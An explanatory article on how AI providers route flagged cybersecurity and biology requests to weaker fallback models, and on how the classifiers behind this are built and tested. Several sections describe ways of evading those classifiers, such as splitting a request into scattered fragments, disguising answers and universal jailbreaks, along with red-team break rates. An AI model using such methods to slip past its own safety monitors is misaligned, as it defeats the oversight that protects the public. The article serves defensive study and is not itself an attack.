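# Routing sensitive requests to a different AI model as a safeguard against misuse, and how it is evaded

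## What it means to route a request for safety

Some companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, do not let their strongest model answer every request. Software checks each request and sends those that look dangerous to a different model. Routing means choosing automatically which model answers a request, and here the purpose is to prevent misuse. OpenAI added such a safeguard to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

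Both companies worry most about cybersecurity and biology because so much work in those fields is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair asks much the same questions as an attacker who wants to exploit it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the danger as uplift, which is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools already give. A model provides no uplift by repeating a fact that any search engine can find, even an alarming one, but it provides a great deal by producing a working attack on software that nobody knew was vulnerable.

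### One flagged request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens when someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Fable 5.2 is the strongest model Anthropic offers to the general public as of November 2026.

The request first goes through a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check whether a request or answer falls into a restricted category. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request, and they cover everything the model reads, including the user's message, files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. Text that someone else wrote can therefore cause a user's request to be flagged.

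If a classifier flags the request, Fable does not answer, or stops partway through its answer. This differs from an ordinary refusal, in which the model itself declines to help. The two are easy to confuse because a developer using Anthropic's programming interface (API) receives the same stop signal, "refusal", in both cases. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, an attached category identifies which classifier caused a block.

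The Claude app then runs the same request again, in the same conversation, on Claude Opus 4.8. This step is the fallback, in which a less capable model (the fallback model, here Opus 4.8) handles a request that a classifier flagged on a stronger one. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the request may fail again. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the model that wrote the reply.

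Not every flagged request goes to a second model. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. API customers get no fallback until they configure one. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train an imitation, are blocked and not rerouted.

"Less capable" is also relative. Opus 5 is the fallback model for biology requests flagged on Fable 5.2, but it has cybersecurity classifiers too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some requests flagged by those classifiers go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic fits the safeguards to what each model can do, so the same model may be the stronger model in one field and the fallback in another.

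### Other reasons to route

Most research on routing aims to save money, not to improve safety. A provider keeps a pool of models at different prices and chooses one for each query, as *MemBoost* (2026) describes. Many systems try a cheap model first and turn to an expensive one only when the first answer looks poor. Another common method is a threshold rule, which *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) illustrates with a system called RouteLLM. Let w(q) be the estimated probability that a person would prefer the strong model's answer to query q over the weak model's. The router picks the strong model when w(q) > α and the weak one otherwise. Raising the cutoff α saves money but lowers quality somewhat.

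Routing can also protect a vulnerable user. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing the system, which switched models message by message and only temporarily.

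Routing against misuse can use the threshold rule, with the estimated probability of harm in place of w(q), but it can require the opposite routing decision. A cost router would send a hard exploit-writing task to the strong model, which is the model a misuse router must keep it from. For anyone building such a system, a more important difference is that attackers have a strong reason to deceive a misuse router, while people asking for spreadsheet help have little reason to deceive a cost router. An attacker may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Misuse routing must therefore recognize disguised harmful requests while still letting through the honest requests they resemble.

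### Two paths for a cybersecurity request

When a general user's cybersecurity request is flagged as sensitive, it normally goes to a weaker general model. General users don't have access to the specialized cybersecurity model.

A specialist model is one trained for, or allowed to do, sensitive work in one field. Anthropic and OpenAI make theirs differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model; Fable has strong safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI made a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by training its general model GPT-5.6 Sol further for security tasks and for fewer refusals, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and Daybreak Red is the access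 tier that includes the specialist models.

| Company | General user whose cybersecurity request is flagged | Approved user doing authorised security work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asks Fable 5.2; Opus 4.8, a weaker general model, answers | Uses Mythos 5.2 after approval through the Cyber Verification Program |
| OpenAI | Asks a standard model; a fallback model may answer, or OpenAI may delay or block the request | Uses GPT-5.6-Cyber after approval for Daybreak Red |

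OpenAI's entry for the general user is more complicated than Anthropic's because OpenAI uses fallback as one of several responses. The clearest example of fallback is from early 2026, when OpenAI sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. By November 2026, OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak told users that a safety system might block, slow or reroute a request, and that they might see a message about a fallback model. According to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a flagged request in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may instead wait for another automated check, after which the answer either continues or does not appear. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* suggests that developers using the API are more likely to get an error or temporarily lose access than to receive a weaker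 model's answer.

On the approved path, a person or organisation passes a review and then somebody selects the specialist model, so requests do not go to it automatically. OpenAI says that turning on Daybreak Red in an API request does not switch the request to GPT-6 Cyber, its newer specialist model, which needs a separate approval.

Flagged requests from strangers must not be routed to a specialist model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, because that would send the most worrying requests to the model least likely to refuse them. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% for users with the lower Daybreak tier. The test measures willingness to respond, which is what matters here, not skill. On another internal evaluation, which asked models to find and report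 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports.

### Refusing, withholding and removing

The oldest alternative is refusal, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. This requires no second model, but it denies help to honest people with dual-use questions. OpenAI gives the example of a question about the wiring that sets off fireworks, where a refusal would be useless to someone who is only trying to repair a display. For GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions", which trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. This allows responses between a full answer and a refusal, but it still relies on the strong model itself to determine what is safe.

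A model can misjudge which requests to refuse when someone is trying to mislead it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests that used jailbreaks to seek cybersecurity help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. Despite this large improvement, Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with classifiers and later investigation. Routing is better understood as a further layer of protection alongside refusal than as an alternative to it.

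Fallback still gives a suspicious user an answer, but it gives an attacker nothing new, because anyone can select Opus 4.8 from the menu and ask it directly. Honest users get a usable reply, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. This argument holds only while the fallback model is itself safe enough for general release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* relies on the fallback model being less capable: Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability and so cannot assist a malicious user as much.

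A developer can also withhold the model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. People without access can't misuse the model by evading a classifier. But to keep them from a small part of what the model can do, the developer denies them all of it, including help with ordinary programming. This also affects defenders outside the chosen group, and OpenAI expects attackers to get similar tools from elsewhere soon. Withholding has so far proved hard to sustain. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version came less than three months later.

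The most thorough remedy would be a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training text, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. If either method worked well, far fewer requests would need routing. Anthropic has tried something similar, and ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7.

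Dual-use knowledge is hard to separate into harmful and harmless parts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "concept bleeding", in which erasing harmful tasks damages harmless ones because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. Filtering has a similar problem because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that discarding whole documents throws out good text with the bad. Labelling the text is also expensive, and Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that larger models learn from so few examples that even a small amount of mislabelled material could bring back the unwanted ability.

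Removing hazardous knowledge from a model still offers protection when someone downloads the model and runs it without the router, whereas routing works only where the developer runs the service. How well removal protects these open-weight models depends on how easily further training restores the knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and suppressed it during a model's initial training. Restoring the model's grasp of medical text then took over 20 times as much medical training text as after filtering alone. The model had one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The paper also reports that unlearning done after initial training can be undone rapidly.

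Removal also takes the ability away from every user of a hosted service, including the hospital's security team, so a developer who wanted to serve that team would need to train a second model. With routing, Anthropic can run one model and vary the safeguards around it.

### The bet

Routing also has drawbacks. The developer must check every request. Some harmless requests will trigger a classifier (false positives), and the users who sent them get a weaker answer than they wanted. Users also lose some privacy, because by default Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

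Developers hope that routing lets most users keep the strong model while putting its dangerous abilities out of reach. The evidence that most users keep the strong model is fairly good. In early data from June 2026, Anthropic found that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as the less restricted Mythos 5. In a later comparison on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

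Average fallback rates hide large differences between users, from a novelist who may never see the fallback notice to a virologist who may see it all day. Anthropic warns people who do security work to expect high fallback rates, and does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

Anthropic reports that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, in tests where nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. The 95% figure measures only how rarely the system diverts a session. A router that diverted one session in thirty at random could match it, so the figure doesn't show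 whether the system diverts the right sessions.

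## Deciding which requests to divert

The people building a classifier first have to write down what it should catch, which depends on the harm the developer wants to prevent. Anthropic guards against cyberattacks, biological weapons, and rivals copying its models.

### Three kinds of misuse

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and reduces the skill they require. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

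Models have since become much better attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested them on a simulated company network it built, called Zero Energy. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model must find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

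AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Developers deciding which requests to divert can still use it as a rough guide to what the safeguards have to block.

The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the top "elite" class.

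Diverting more harmless questions is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Oathout and colleagues, who test models for the company Scale, argue that refusing by default does little harm in most areas of AI safety, because the people who ask for dangerous detail mostly shouldn't have it. In cybersecurity, most of the people asking are developers, students and defenders. Their argument leaves out virologists and vaccine researchers, who need some of that detail for their work, and Anthropic has revised its biology classifier since launch. The extra diversions in biology are still justified, because an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people and nobody can patch it.

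Distillation copies a model by training a cheaper one on its answers. The copy could have much of the original's ability without any of its classifiers. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, lists distillation among the requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model at launch. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, by contrast, now get no such fallback.

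### Anthropic's four categories

Cybersecurity has the most detailed public rules of these three areas. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories and describes how it intends its classifiers to handle each. It uses "blocking" to mean only that Fable does not answer, so a fallback model may still respond.

Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic puts an activity in this category if it helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or can do extreme harm. Some prohibited activities have more legitimate uses than ransomware does. For example, professional testers regularly practise evading detection software, but Anthropic prohibits help with this because it appears so often in real attacks.

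High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (trying to break into a system, normally with the owner's permission), exploit development and gaining higher privileges on a machine. These are ordinary tasks for security professionals, but they look like attacks because they imitate them. Their legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier can't determine either from the request. Anthropic therefore aims to block all these tasks on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows.

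Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now lets approved organisations use several of its models for penetration testing and exploit development. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain off limits to every approved customer. For professionals, the top two categories differ in practice because those who prove their identity can use the models for much of the high-risk work, but not for the worst of the prohibited work.

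Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. People do this more often to defend than to attack, and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests. It still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, deliberately flagging requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Benign use includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic sees little or no chance of abuse in these tasks and regards any block on them as a probable error. The subject of a request does not reliably show its category, since taking malware apart is benign but debugging it for use is prohibited.

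The classifiers may flag more requests than the categories suggest. Anthropic counts incident response as benign, but also lists it among the activities for which a professional might want verified access.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability differently from writing an exploit for it, though the two can be consecutive steps in one attack. Defenders must know about a flaw to fix it, but they can often fix it without a working exploit. Security researchers have long held that responsible disclosure of flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic notes that the US government agrees. A classifier that blocked every search for flaws would therefore do defenders considerable harm.

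Offensive and defensive security work overlap. Attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation. But defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and Anthropic says that such exploit validation may require verified access.

Anthropic also makes an exception for "high-uplift" vulnerabilities, meaning those that other widely available models can't easily find, and treats searching for them as high-risk dual use. This rule is difficult to apply because the difficulty of finding a flaw isn't known until it has been found. A user might send the same request, "Check this code", whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few specialists would notice. A classifier that reads the answer as well as the request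 is more likely to apply the rule correctly, because it can take into account what the model found.

### Judging a request by its content

Anthropic's categories are mostly lists of activities. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose scoring each request instead. They start from an inconsistency in existing models. Three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried it out with another, although the actions requested were identical. Anyone can lie about their purpose, so Linder and colleagues ignore the stated purpose and rate five properties of the technical content:

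- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is the likely harm if the user means to attack, including how far it could spread and how easily anyone could reverse it.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the model's answer, from that of a layperson to that of someone with ten or more years in security.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
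- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often honest people make such a request.

A developer can estimate what an answer is worth to an attacker by combining the harm of the attack with how much the answer increases its chance of success. That increase depends on how much of the work the model does and how much expertise the attacker would otherwise need. If one answer could serve several attacks, the developer can average over them or use the worst case. The value to defenders depends on how much an answer helps and how often people need it. It also depends on the task's complexity, because expert help is worth more to a defender who lacks expertise.

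The developer then chooses a rule. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other rules use all five properties.

The scores can distinguish requests that MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, classifies the same way. For example, one request asks how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do this on a Cisco Meraki network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low in risk, simple and quite common. They rate the Cisco request as medium in risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices have weaker means of detecting an intruder.

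The scheme is not ready to run as a classifier. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective". The experts also rated each request in isolation, so an attacker could divide a job into pieces that all score well.

### One request under both schemes

Suppose a developer asks Fable to scan a private codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws in web applications. The table shows how the classification changes as the developer asks for more. The ratings in the last column come from Linder and colleagues, and the categories in the middle column follow from Anthropic's definitions.

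| Request about the codebase | Anthropic's category | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Look for syntax errors | Benign | None or almost none |
| Look for common security flaws | Low-risk dual use | Minimal |
| Look for flaws and write exploits for them | High-risk dual use | Meaningful |
| Look for flaws, write exploits and use them on systems found online | High-risk dual use | Full or nearly full |

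The plain scan for flaws should pass easily under the content-based framework, because it does little of an attacker's work and because Linder and colleagues rate a close variant, which also asks for repairs, as quite common among defenders. Under Anthropic's scheme, the same scan is low-risk dual use, so the safety margin may catch it and Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The developer would probably lose little if the flaws are common, since weaker models can find those too.

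The schemes differ in how they treat common requests. Linder and colleagues count frequency as a reason to allow a request, since refusing a common one inconveniences many people. Anthropic's categories don't explicitly include frequency, although the company can adjust its safety margin when too many honest users complain.

The schemes also measure difficulty differently. If the scan found a flaw that no other available model could find, Anthropic would want to block the result as high-uplift. Linder and colleagues rate complexity against human experience, so their rating would stay the same even if other models improved.

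Researchers and developers also disagree about whether a user's stated intent should matter. Linder and colleagues disregard it, whether it is good or bad. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved professionals. Similarly, when Oathout and colleagues grade models, they give no credit for a cover story, but they treat a working scanner as a more serious failure if the user has named a victim than if the user asked to check their own code. It makes sense to give more weight to stated bad intent than to stated good intent, because attackers have a strong reason to lie about their purpose and honest users rarely have a reason to claim a malicious one.

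### What other models can already do

A model's uplift changes whenever other models change. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before anyone else would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today doesn't help at all, because every scanner detects it.

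A developer therefore has to keep measuring the alternatives, especially open-weight models. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues compared six models using 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, had violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model had a rate below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

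These figures measure willingness to help more than the quality of the help. Each test also used a single prompt, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. But the gap is wide enough to show that someone refused by the strictest closed models can find another model willing to help.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), is the most worrying of these alternatives. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that in Anthropic's tests it could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards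 on.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress that contrast, but there is no serious doubt that safeguards on downloaded models are weak. In its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, so the problem extends beyond cybersecurity.

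All this supports the objection that routing hurts only honest users, since an attacker whom Fable diverts can download GLM-5.3 instead. The lag between closed and open models is also shrinking. AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 repeated it within about five months.

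The best reply is that diversion only has to withhold capabilities that freely available models lack, and they still lack some. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits. Sol never solved Zero Energy, which both Astra models did, and GLM-5.3 is unlikely to do better there than Sol.

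A lead of a few months can also be useful. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software and could start fixing them before attackers had a comparable model.

If this reply is right, developers should stop diverting a type of request once open models handle it equally well. Anthropic's rules do this only in part. They take other models' abilities into account for requests to find vulnerabilities, but treat all exploit development as high-risk. Diverting a request for a simple exploit that GLM-5.3 could write delays a professional tester and barely slows an attacker.

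A blanket rule is easier for a classifier to apply, but Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* suggests a more selective one. Under that rule, a model could refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but help with older flaws that should already be patched on most systems.

The danger from open models may also be smaller than Anthropic fears. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence, since victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. But if such a capable model does little damage when it is openly available, the case for diverting similar requests on closed models is weaker too.

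### Adding a category for cryptography

The list of requests to divert also grows when a model acquires a new dangerous ability. Claude had already found mistakes that programmers made when using sound algorithms in cryptographic software. Anthropic later reported that Claude could find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. A flaw in a standard algorithm can affect everyone who relies on it, not just the users of one piece of software.

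On December 8, 2026, Anthropic prohibited using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. It added safeguards to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same day. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the safeguards cover attacks on current standard algorithms, on the replacements meant to withstand quantum computers, and on the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic does not intend to restrict adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code. It thus treats flaws in a program, which its owner can repair, differently from flaws in the algorithm itself.

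The new category covers some work that Anthropic used to consider fairly safe. Its earlier list classed testing cryptographic protocols for research as low-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory and computational complexity. It expects them to affect fewer than six in 100,000 Opus sessions. A small group of mathematicians and cryptographers will probably account for many of those sessions.

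These limits also apply to approved security professionals, unlike the limits on penetration testing. Verified access works when a trustworthy person can use a dangerous result safely, such as by attacking only systems they have permission to test. A new method of breaking a standard algorithm is harder to contain, because it would work on anybody's systems once it leaked. This would explain the stricter rule, though Anthropic has not given it as the reason.

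Anthropic describes the flagged requests as blocked and names no fallback model for them. *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026) also describes them as blocked. But Anthropic also uses "blocked" for cyber requests that Opus 4.8 then answers, so the word alone doesn't rule out a fallback in the Claude app. A developer building on Claude should plan for getting no answer.

Okeke also quotes Eylam Milner, of the security firm Echo, who expects open models to catch up in five to six months and says such safeguards "buy time, not safety". Others object to companies setting these limits themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, and the US National Security Agency has proposed rules that would restrict how far commercial AI users can probe cryptographic algorithms for weaknesses.

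## Detecting those requests

A list of restricted activities works as a safeguard only if software can check each incoming request against it. The classifiers that do this are usually language models, and developers train them largely on examples written by other language models.

### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method that Anthropic's current safeguards grew out of. The developers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmless list is essential for limiting wrong flags because it teaches the classifier not to flag chemistry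 in general.

A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers multiply these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

The developers train a smaller language model on these labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is harmful, as a score between 0 and 1. They then choose a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it and lets the rest through.

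Checking an answer is harder than checking a request because the model is still writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users expect to see them as they appear. The answer classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. For an answer t₁…t_T, the score after token k is p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k), the estimated probability that the full answer will be harmful (y = 1). The service stops the answer once the score passes the threshold. It can't undo a stop, so the highest score so far decides the outcome. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they trained the classifier on this running maximum.

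In automated tests with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen in training, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. The classifiers increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also found that, in one test, the service kept sending up to 128 tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. This fault outside the classifier at first made a tester's attack look like a universal jailbreak.

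Anthropic adapted this method for cybersecurity. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company started with a set of prohibited cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it most feared, and kept adding attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps on its own, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

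Written rules also make a classifier easier to revise. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts for comments. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still flagged harmful and dual-use research. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

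### Checking the answer against the request

The 2025 system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and the answer classifier had no access to the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that exploited this separation. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into fragments and scatters them through harmless material, so the request classifier does not detect it. An obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has seen the request can understand it.

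Disguises of this kind make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but only 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

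Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer in light of the request. They paid testers to attack both systems and counted a serious break whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. Two breaks are too few for a precise comparison, but the time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Attacks that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find on the older system, while the only one found on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

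### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the older pair. Most traffic is plainly harmless, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less computing in front of it. This first classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Frequent false alarms at this first stage are acceptable, because users normally notice nothing when a harmless exchange is passed on.

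The more compute-intensive second classifier receives only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it cannot correct the first one's misses. If the first classifier catches a share r₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second catches a share r₂ of the harmful exchanges passed to it, the system catches r₁ × r₂. Developers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag nearly all harmful exchanges, even though this also flags many harmless ones.

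The current design uses a linear probe as its low-compute stage. A probe is a small formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. It calculates p = σ(Wᵀψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations at a given token, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example with Google's Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

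Each label used to train a probe covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They then weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens the probe scores as harmless therefore add little to the total error, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

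When the probe passes an exchange on, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the separate classifier's score. The combination beats either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The table compares four successive systems on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
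|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last row describes a system that Anthropic ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for further checking and the system flagged 0.05%, so the further check cleared about 99% of what the probe had sent. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious way around it, which did not work on all eight questions.

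These results are strong, with some qualifications. The probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, although they needed automated tools and much effort. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, but the system screened only for a narrow set of weapons topics, so the figure is a poor guide to Fable, whose classifiers cover a much wider range of topics.

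Fable 5's cyber safeguard has the same two stages, a probe on all traffic followed by a trained language model. Developers can choose what the first stage detects. Cunningham and colleagues train theirs to detect jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's biology safeguard starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that forwards anything "cyber related", which seems closer to OpenAI's approach. A topic filter is harder to fool with an innocent cover story, since a cover story about security is still about security, but it sends more traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute.

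### Text the user never typed

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and stored memory, so a request to summarize an incident report could trigger a flag if the report quotes the attacker's code. The flagged text stays in the conversation, and Anthropic warns users who switch back to Fable after a fallback that the same safeguards may send them to the weaker model again.

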